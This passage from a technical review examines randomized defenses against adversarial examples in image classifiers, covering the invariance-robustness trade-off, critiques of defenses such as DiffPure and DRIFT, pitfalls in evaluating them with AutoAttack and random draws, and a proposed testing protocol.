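Keeping the seed secret only partly solves the problem. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) explains that ordinary random number generators produce the same sequence from the same seed, and that anyone who knows a generator's internal state can predict its future output. An operator could derive each draw from a secret key and the submitted image, so that resubmitting the image would give the same answer. But an attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel's brightness by a single level.

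A fixed set of draws is also easier to overfit. For example, if the random resizing defense had always used the 21 patterns in the original ensemble-pattern test, the C&W attack would have defeated it on almost every image.

Randomized smoothing loses its certificate if the attacker knows the noise in advance, because the certificate assumes that the noise is independent of the submitted image. The fixed-seed version did about as well as the random one under PGD, but a result for one attack cannot replace the certificate.

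Certificates can also fail if the random numbers are faulty. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 produced by a common random number generator, which made the certification procedure misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's standard randomness tests with their default settings. This attack requires control over the defender's software, which is far more access than a user who submits images has.

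### Noise only during training

Another option is to use randomness only in training, so that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. In the low-voltage training by Omidi and colleagues, for example, arithmetic errors act like random noise in every weight update, but the finished networks are deterministic.

They trained three networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) on MNIST or CIFAR-10, lowering the voltage from 1.03 volts to between 0.81 and 0.84. This made the networks more accurate under PGD and reduced power use during training by a reported 33.9% to 38.8%, close to the reduction expected if power use varies with the square of the voltage.

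It is uncertain why accuracy improved. Almost all the errors affected a number's fractional digits and not its order of magnitude, and running a trained network at low voltage hardly changed its accuracy. Omidi and colleagues suggest that many tiny errors over a whole training run move the network towards a more robust solution. They gave each pair of networks the same starting weights and random seeds, but even a tiny arithmetic error can change the course of training. Repeated training runs at each voltage would show whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs.

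Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary. Since the tested networks were deterministic, stronger gradient attacks could check them without averaging over random draws.

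## The trade-off between invariance and robustness

Adding randomness at inference usually requires training the network on it too, as in BaRT and randomized smoothing. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection the randomness was supposed to give.

Their argument is about invariance, the degree to which a model's answer stays the same under the defense's random transformations. Let F be the classifier and t_θ a transformation with random settings θ. The classifier is fully invariant if

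$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every input } x$$

If F is invariant to the transformations, its answers stay the same on all inputs, including attacked ones. An image that fools F then fools the defended classifier whichever transformation is drawn, so the attacker can ignore the defense. If F is not invariant, the transformations change some of its answers. An accurate classifier is right about most ordinary images, so most changes to its answers on these images turn right answers into wrong ones.

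Training on transformed images teaches a network to be invariant to those transformations on ordinary images, but its predictions may still change when attacked images are transformed. Most attempts to avoid the trade-off rely on this difference.

### The one-dimensional model

Gao and colleagues work through the argument for a problem where the input is a single number x. The two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The attacker can move x by up to ε. Without a defense, the best classifier outputs the sign of x.

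The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ², which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. The sum x + θ has mean y + 1 and variance 1 + σ², so the center of one class moves to 0 and that of the other to 2. The designer can then do one of three things:

- **Keep the old classifier.** The boundary at 0 now runs through the middle of class −1, so half of that class gets the wrong answer.
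- **Retrain.** The boundary moves to 1, halfway between the classes.
- **Retrain and vote over many draws.** After retraining, the noise pushes an input up as often as down. With unlimited votes it cancels, and the answer is again the sign of x.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. They call this robust accuracy, a term that usually means the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, so "survival rate" is a clearer name. With s = √(1 + σ²) and Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the survival rates are

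$$\underbrace{\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}}_{\text{undefended}}\qquad
\underbrace{\frac{\Phi(-\varepsilon/s)+\Phi((2-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/s)}}_{\text{noise, not retrained}}\qquad
\underbrace{\frac{\Phi((1-\varepsilon)/s)}{\Phi(1/s)}}_{\text{noise, retrained}}$$

The table gives the results for σ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The second column shows invariance, measured as the share of inputs that get the same answer with and without the defense.

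| Classifier | Same answer as undefended | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 75% | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 82% | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, unlimited votes | 100% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

As the designer restores invariance, the survival rate falls from 85.7% to 83.9% and then to 82.2%, the same as with no defense.

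### Why the measured gain is misleading

Accuracy under attack rises as the survival rate falls, from 60.9% to 63.8% and then to 69.1% for the undefended classifier, which is also more accurate than either noisy one when there is no attack. After retraining, the noise reduces the share of inputs that the attacker can flip from 15.0% to 12.2%, but it lowers clean accuracy by 8.1 points. The defense looks more robust only because the survival rate excludes inputs that the noise already causes the classifier to get wrong.

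The effect is more obvious with heavier noise. With σ = 10, the retrained classifier is right on only 54% of inputs, little better than guessing, yet 96% of its correct answers remain correct under attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this "robustness" to the errors that the defense introduces, and contrast it with adversarial training, which does not introduce errors on purpose.

The formulas also assume that the defense uses the same θ before and after the attack. If it draws a new θ for each query, the survival rate is about 75% without retraining and 72% with it. Both rates are below the undefended classifier's 82% because the new noise alone reverses some correct answers.

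### What the theorem covers

Gao and colleagues prove that in this model the survival rate strictly decreases as invariance increases. The theorem, which Gao and colleagues prove in their appendix, assumes that:

- The defense only adds θ to the input.
- Retraining only moves the boundary, k, towards its best position at 1.
- Voting starts only after retraining, with a large number of votes.
- σ and ε are both 1.

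The last assumption makes the result weaker than it sounds. For a single draw with the boundary at k, accuracy under attack is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{k-1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{1-k}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]=\frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of k. It is also 1/2 for the undefended classifier. The survival rate is therefore 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, which gives 70.4% without retraining, 65.8% with retraining and 59.4% with unlimited votes. (One passage in the appendix gives the first figure as 67.7%, which is the value for unlimited votes without retraining.) For these parameters, the theorem only restates that retraining and voting improve clean accuracy.

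When the attacker's budget is larger than 1, noise raises accuracy under attack. At ε = 1.5, the undefended classifier is right 30.9% of the time, and the noisy one is right 36.2% of the time with retraining and 39.1% without. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the attacker is too strong for this improvement to be useful.

The argument about full invariance holds for any transformation and any number of classes, but the claim about partial invariance is harder to extend. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows as the network gives the same class to a larger share of noisy copies of an image, so training for invariance increases the guaranteed robustness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only considers retraining that moves a boundary. Training a deep network on noise can produce a different and more robust classifier, even if the random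 draws at inference add no robustness.

Choosing between two models at random is another exception. In the favorable case of the two-model game, it halves the attacker's success rate without changing any answer on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues limit their claims to defenses that transform the input, although they think the findings may apply to all stochastic defenses.

### Fine-tuning experiments

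To test the trade-off on images, Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy on Imagenette. They ran each defense on this network and then on a copy fine-tuned for 30 epochs on images transformed by the defense. Each defended network predicted by majority vote over 500 draws. They attacked with 200 steps of A-PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and one draw per step.

The first defense was a reduced BaRT with up to six transformations: noise, two kinds of blur, a swirl, reduced color precision and changes to frequency components. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. Much of the robustness disappeared early in fine-tuning, before clean accuracy had recovered. Gao and colleagues infer that a designer could not keep the robustness by stopping fine-tuning early.

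The second defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. Before fine-tuning, an attacker aiming for a chosen class almost never succeeded at noise levels of 0.3 or more. Fine-tuning made this attack much more successful.

The BaRT result is convincing because an attack that succeeds on nearly every image leaves no robustness under any measure. The noise result has other possible explanations. The attack did not average gradients, and fine-tuning may have made the gradients less noisy, which would have improved the attack even if the number of adversarial examples had stayed the same. Gao and colleagues observed that networks trained on heavier noise produced smoother perturbations, which supports this possibility. They defend the design by saying that they were comparing two networks under the same attack, whatever its strength.

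The 500 votes also removed nearly all the randomness from the answers, both before and after fine-tuning. The theorem does not cover voting without retraining, but in the one-dimensional model, unlimited votes put the unretrained boundary at x = −1. The resulting classifier is deterministic, with an accuracy of 73.9% on clean inputs and 62.1% under attack. Its survival rate is 84.1%, higher than the undefended classifier's 82.2%, so a badly placed boundary can look like a defense even without randomness.

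Results on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of measure matters for real networks. Gao and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps with 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255, trying to move every image into one chosen class.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
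| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

At the highest noise level, the network without fine-tuning did no better than guessing among ten classes. The attack probably failed because the network was hardly responding to the image. At σ = 0.25, without fine-tuning, at most 14.7% of images were both correctly classified before the attack and resistant to it. With fine-tuning, at least 48.4% were, assuming the worst case in which every successful attack hit a correctly classified image. The same comparison favors fine-tuning at the two higher noise levels and is inconclusive at the lowest. Fine-tuning thus made the attack succeed more often, but it also greatly increased the number of images that the network classified correctly and the attack could not move to its target.

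### The prediction about DiffPure

Gao and colleagues also applied their argument to DiffPure, which adds noise, reducing invariance, and then removes the noise, restoring it. They reasoned that if the noise removal were perfect, attacking the whole system would be the same as attacking the classifier alone. They could not test the argument on DiffPure because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, but they suspected that the original evaluation had used too few attack steps and random draws.

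Later attacks confirmed that suspicion. Liu and Wei cite an evaluation in which accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers.

But DiffPure does not work as the prediction assumed. Liu and Wei found that changing DiffPure's random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the submitted image did. DiffPure is therefore far from restoring one fixed image, even though the classifier labels most purified images correctly. DiffPure also shrinks small differences between images when the noise is fixed, which the one-dimensional model's defense cannot do because it only adds a number.

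### Proposals for separating the two effects

Gao and colleagues suggest that future defenses should stop relying on random variation for robustness or ensure that it affects only adversarial inputs. They propose splitting a task into independent parts, each sufficient for a correct answer, and choosing among them at random. A defense could use separate patches of an image, different frequency bands of a recording, different types of sensor data, or models that don't share weaknesses. They add that randomness must be combined with another source of robustness.

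Whether splitting the input helps depends on the norm. Suppose a defense picks one of four separate patches, and the attacker has to fool the classifier on all of them. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker must divide the budget among the patches, and an equal split gives each patch a perturbation half as large as the full budget allows. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel has its own limit, so the attacker can use the full budget on all four patches. Patches are a better defense against an attacker who can alter only a small part of the image, and the work on patches that Gao and colleagues cite addresses that problem.

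Models with different weaknesses are also hard to build, as ARC's success against the three DVERGE networks showed.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) write in a blog post on the same research, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, that they found no evidence that these defenses work against white-box attackers. They do expect randomness to hinder attackers who can make only a few queries.

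### Defenses that claim a better trade-off

*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) concerns such attackers. It reports that fine-tuning vision transformers on their own randomness improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy, which seems to contradict the trade-off. One model had 92.6% robust accuracy and 81.4% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy over all images cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 92.6% is probably the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack. In that case, the model classified about 75% of all images correctly under attack.

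Other designers combine randomness with adversarial training, as Gao and colleagues recommend. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits a network's features into two groups, one meant to contain the features useful for recognition and the other the rest. It randomly masks the second group more heavily and fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples. Its test with EOT used only ten steps, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD. The masking defense needs a longer EOT test, because Parametric Noise Injection also combined noise with adversarial training and its apparent gain disappeared under EOT.

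*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses the amount of noise for each image separately, which comes close to varying only on adversarial inputs. It reports better clean and robust accuracy than earlier purification methods on ImageNet under PGD with EOT. An attacker might look for perturbations that receive little noise, much as attackers of the dropout detector found images on which the masks agreed. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) transforms the input in several ways, reverses each transformation in the network's features, and combines the results. It claims to make attacks harder even for someone who knows the method. Because the defense averages over the transformations, any lasting benefit must come from a better average decision boundary.

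*DRIFT* is the most direct attempt to make a network invariant on ordinary images but not on attacked ones. It places four small trainable filters in front of an unchanged classifier. One part of the training loss rewards correct answers through every filter, and another penalizes filters whose gradients point in similar directions. The aim is for the classifier to give the same answer through every filter on ordinary images, while a perturbation that works through one filter fails through the others.

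The designers report 84.7% clean accuracy for one ImageNet network and 53.8% under PGD with EOT at a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack with EOT reduced accuracy to 50.1%. In the text, they emphasize a higher figure, 60.2%, from an attack that added BPDA. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaced exact gradients with worse ones. When the designers left out the penalties on similar gradients, accuracy under the adaptive attack fell to 3.7%.

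DRIFT's theorem covers a perturbation built for a single filter, whereas EOT targets all four. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average is at an angle of 60° to each. A small ℓ2 step along the average then raises the loss through every filter half as much as an equally long step designed for that filter alone. Perpendicular gradients therefore slow the attack but don't stop it. The proof also squares the cosine between two gradients without explanation, although the increase in loss is proportional to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, the loss rises by 10% of the full increase, not the 1% obtained by squaring.

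The DRIFT paper presents a plot of smooth loss around an image as evidence that the defense does not hide its gradients. The plot extends only about 0.012 from the image in each of two random directions, while a perturbation with a budget of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.

The gap between 3.7% and 53.8% could mean that the filters have different weaknesses or that the penalties make the average gradient a poor guide for PGD. If the defense uses one filter per query, an attack that handles the filters one at a time, such as ARC, could help show which explanation is right. This test would take little compute, because DRIFT reportedly takes 0.4 milliseconds per image and an attacker can compute the exact average over four filters.

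## How many random draws an evaluation needs

Each extra draw per step slows an attack, so evaluators with limited computing time have to choose between more draws, more steps and more test images. A poor choice can make a weak defense look strong. Careless scoring can also overstate an attack's strength.

### Published attacks with averaging switched off

Gao and colleagues tested whether earlier attacks had needed EOT. They took the code of attacks that had succeeded on 100% of images against each of five defenses, set the number of draws per step to one, and adjusted the number of steps and the step size where necessary.

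| Defense | Original attack (steps × draws) | Steps with one draw | Change in step size | Success with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations by Guo and colleagues | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 100 times smaller | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | None | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | None | 100% |
| Defense by Xiao and colleagues | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | About 25 times smaller | 98.4% |
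| Defense by Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | Half as large | 96.1% |

Random resizing and padding fell to 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000. The activation-pruning test probably used the faulty implementation from 2018.

The other three attacks needed smaller steps, and two of them also needed many more steps. The last row shows why. Suppose a single draw gives the right sign for some pixel only 52% of the time. With the original 100 steps of 0.2 brightness levels, one draw per step would move the pixel 0.8 levels in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so it would end up on the right side only about 66% of the time. If we ignore the limit on the perturbation, 4,000 steps of 0.1 levels would move it 16 levels on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The pixel would then almost always end up on the right side.

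Switching off EOT saved no computation against this last defense, because both attacks used 4,000 gradients. The attack with EOT was also slightly more successful and easier to run in parallel.

Gao and colleagues found the same equivalence for a simple defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using either 50 steps with one draw per step or 10 steps with five draws per step. Both attacks succeeded every time, and both succeeded 99.0% of the time when they had to produce a chosen class.

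These results show that one draw per step can be enough against a weakly randomized defense, but a defense that survives such an attack may still not be robust. Gao and colleagues already knew that each of the five defenses could be broken, whereas someone testing a new defense may mistake the failure of a badly tuned attack for robustness.

### Where averaging gives a stronger attack

Averaging gradients over several draws per step becomes more useful as the noise gets stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that classify images with added Gaussian noise, trying to make them output a chosen class. At a noise level of 0.25, one draw per step worked well if the attack ran for enough steps. At 0.5, they compared two attacks that each computed 1,000 gradients per image, using the best step size they had tried for each. The attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded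 on 40.3% of images, while the attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%.

With about 1,000 test images, a gap of 5.5 points is unlikely to be chance. Averaging therefore helped here, although one draw per step is better in the idealized theory. More computation might have raised both percentages, so neither is a final measure of robustness.

By contrast, BaRT's noise transformations alone were not random enough for averaging to matter. Attacks using ten steps with ten draws per step and 100 steps with one draw per step both succeeded on nearly every image. Gao and colleagues add that averaging is more likely to help an attacker who wants the model to predict a particular wrong class, because this goal is stricter and may require more precise gradients.

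### Why AutoAttack can mislead

AutoAttack, which many papers use because it requires little tuning and makes results easier to compare, can be very weak against a randomized defense. Sitawarin and colleagues combined AutoAttack with EOT and tested it on their tuned random-transformation defense. On Imagenette, the defense had 85.5% accuracy under this attack and 6.3% under the attack they designed for it. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.1% and 29.9%.

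Part of the problem is probably that AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. This makes sense for a deterministic model, which will always repeat the mistake. But suppose a randomized defense misclassifies a slightly altered image 5% of the time. If the attack checks the image 100 times, with new random draws each time, the chance of at least one error is 99.4%. The attack will nearly always stop early, with an image that the defense still labels correctly 95% of the time. An evaluator who counts such images as broken will overstate the attack's success, while one who classifies the saved images again will find that the attack hardly worked.

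Noise can also disrupt how AutoAttack chooses its step size. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, describe the rule used by Auto-PGD, the gradient attack in the suite. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and then returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Noise can make good steps appear to lower the loss, so the attack may shorten its steps too soon. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 steps, so noise could reduce the step size to an eighth of its initial value by step 57. The highest recorded loss may also come from an unusual draw rather than a better perturbation.

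AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses runs two forms of Auto-PGD and averages 20 draws per step by default. Averaging makes these errors less likely but does not rule them out.

### Draws for the attack and draws for the score

An evaluation uses random draws both to build the perturbation and to classify the attacked image. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) separate these two stages when testing defenses that clean the image in many random steps, such as DiffPure. They save the attacked images and classify them afterwards with new draws. For one defense, classification took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation, so they could use many more draws for classification than for the attack.

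Scoring with a single draw gave unstable results. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 draws, accuracy was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%. The standard deviation fell from 5.4 points to 1.7. But testing only 60 images still leaves a margin of error of about 12 points, which extra draws cannot reduce.

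Averaging 50 draws also changes the classifier, because it makes the more likely outcome for each image nearly certain. Accuracy can therefore go up or down, as the table shows for 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Attack | Accuracy with one scoring draw | Accuracy with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Auto-PGD with exact gradients | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 55.5% | 61.6% |
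| DiffPure | BPDA | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | Auto-PGD with exact gradients | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Energy-based model | BPDA | 44.1% | 49.8% |

Combining more draws lowered accuracy under the strong attacks and raised it under the weak ones. Scoring with a single draw therefore overstated DiffAttack's success against the averaged classifier by about six points.

The original DiffAttack paper reported an even lower accuracy, 46.9%. Du and colleagues warn that an evaluation overstates an attack's success if it counts the defense's first mistake. In an example they plotted, the loss at that point was much lower than later in the attack, so a new random draw could easily reverse the result. Scoring may not explain the whole gap between 46.9% and 61.6%, because the original test may have differed in other ways.

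Better gradients made a bigger difference than better scoring. Earlier evaluators had approximated DiffPure's gradients because computing them exactly took too much memory. Du and colleagues saved only the intermediate images and the noise, then recomputed each step during the backward pass. This technique, gradient checkpointing, gives the exact gradient for the sampled draws. It roughly doubled the computing time, but the graphics card's memory use no longer grew with the number of steps.

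Both attacks on the energy-based model averaged 20 draws per step, but BPDA left it with 49.8% accuracy and exact gradients left it with 6.1%. These results are for a version that Du and colleagues trained with smooth activation functions. The original used leaky ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines. The defense cleans an input by following the gradient of an energy function, so an attacker who differentiates through the cleaning steps needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a leaky ReLU network. The original kept 53.5% accuracy under BPDA, but that figure may greatly overstate its robustness.

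Du and colleagues used 20 attack draws throughout, so their experiments do not show whether 20 is enough. One DiffPure experiment took nine days on their hardware, which helps explain why evaluators seldom repeat such attacks with more draws.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi and colleagues propose a defense called oscillatory predictive learning. The network's features are small vectors that rotate and pull their neighbors toward a common direction. They start in new random positions for each query. Before learning to classify images, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The training uses no adversarial examples.

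The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack figure is the average for five separately trained networks.

| Attack | Draws per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.8% |
| Square attack | – | 81.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5 | 79.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 76.1% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomized defenses | 20 | 76.6% |
| PGD on a different network, then transferred | – | 70.6% |

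The last attack was the strongest, although it used only an ordinary ResNet-50 and never computed a gradient through the defense. This is a warning sign of masked gradients, so the white-box attacks were probably too weak. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

Combining the existing attacks might already do so. The transferred images lowered the defense's accuracy by 16.2 points, and 100-step PGD lowered it by 10.7. If the two attacks fooled the network on entirely different images, an attacker who chose the better one for each image would reduce accuracy to about 60%.

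The predictive training seemed to add 11.7 points of robustness under AutoAttack, but only 3.5 under the transferred attack. Much of its apparent benefit may therefore come from making the gradients harder to use.

Habibi and colleagues also point out that their result is 5.3 points higher than DiffPure's 71.3% under the same version of AutoAttack. This comparison means little, because attacks with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 42%.

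The main results use a fixed number of draws for each attack, so they don't show whether more draws would reduce accuracy. Attacking a version with fixed starting positions would be more revealing, because the attacker wouldn't need to average over draws. Habibi and colleagues trained such a version and found that it balanced clean and robust accuracy much better than a comparable random one. The random positions may therefore contribute little to the robustness, whether it is real or apparent.

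### Stochastic resonance

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* averages features over shifted versions of an image. The shifts could be chosen at random, but the experiments use every whole-pixel shift up to a chosen distance, which gives 9, 25 or 49 versions of each image. As tested, the defense is deterministic, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient without any random draws.

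In the main CIFAR-10 test, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. The defense raised this to 55.2% against an attacker that ignored it and to 52.4% against one that differentiated through every shift. Accuracy with the defense was lowest, at 49.8%, on AutoAttack images built without regard to the defense, compared with 44.1% for the network alone. The gain under AutoAttack is therefore at most 5.7 points, and an adaptive version of the attack might reduce it. The paper gives no adaptive AutoAttack result, and no adaptive results for the two other types of adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

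The paper presents the memory needed for an adaptive attack as an advantage of the defense. Attacking one ImageNet-sized image required 10.6 GB, which it calls "impractical on standard hardware". The graphics cards that Du and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 have 12 GB, so the attack would fit on one of them. An attacker could also use much less memory by first computing the average features, then backpropagating through one shift at a time and adding up the gradients. This gives the same result as processing all the shifts together.

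The shifts also provide less protection than they would if their responses to a perturbation were uncorrelated. Averaging 49 equally large, uncorrelated responses would reduce the effect to a seventh. Under an adaptive attack on an ImageNet transformer, however, the mean correlation between responses ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. At a correlation of 0.4, averaging reduces the effect only to about 64%.

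### A testing protocol

These results, together with the earlier re-evaluations, support the following procedure for a white-box test:

1. State the decision rule and the success criterion. If the defense answers from one draw, repeat that single-draw answer many times and report how often it is right. Averaging 50 draws into one answer tests a different defense. If attackers can resubmit an image, also report the chance of at least one error over a stated number of attempts.
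2. Use exact gradients wherever the defense is differentiable, with checkpointing if memory is short. For other operations, compare several substitutes, because BaRT's imitation networks did worse than the identity function.
3. Match the loss to the decision rule. For a defense that averages class scores, average them before computing the loss. Try other losses too, since averaging the raw outputs worked better against random transformations. For a random choice among a few models, add an attack such as ARC that checks the error rate directly.
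4. Tune the step size again whenever the number of draws changes.
5. Double the number of draws per step until accuracy stops changing by more than the margin of error, then do the same with the number of steps. Both checks are necessary because extra steps had stopped helping against Parametric Noise Injection when averaging still could, while the attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 steps. A stable result is still weak evidence if the gradients are wrong.
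6. Include attacks that avoid the defense's gradients, such as transferred perturbations, and keep the strongest perturbation found for each image.
7. Choose the perturbation with one set of draws and score it with another, so that a lucky draw does not count as a success.
8. Report confidence intervals and say what they cover. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a margin of about three points. Sitawarin and colleagues' much narrower intervals, of about 0.4 points, come from ten repeated runs, while the 0.8 points that Habibi and colleagues report is the standard deviation between five trained networks. Neither includes the uncertainty from the choice of test images.
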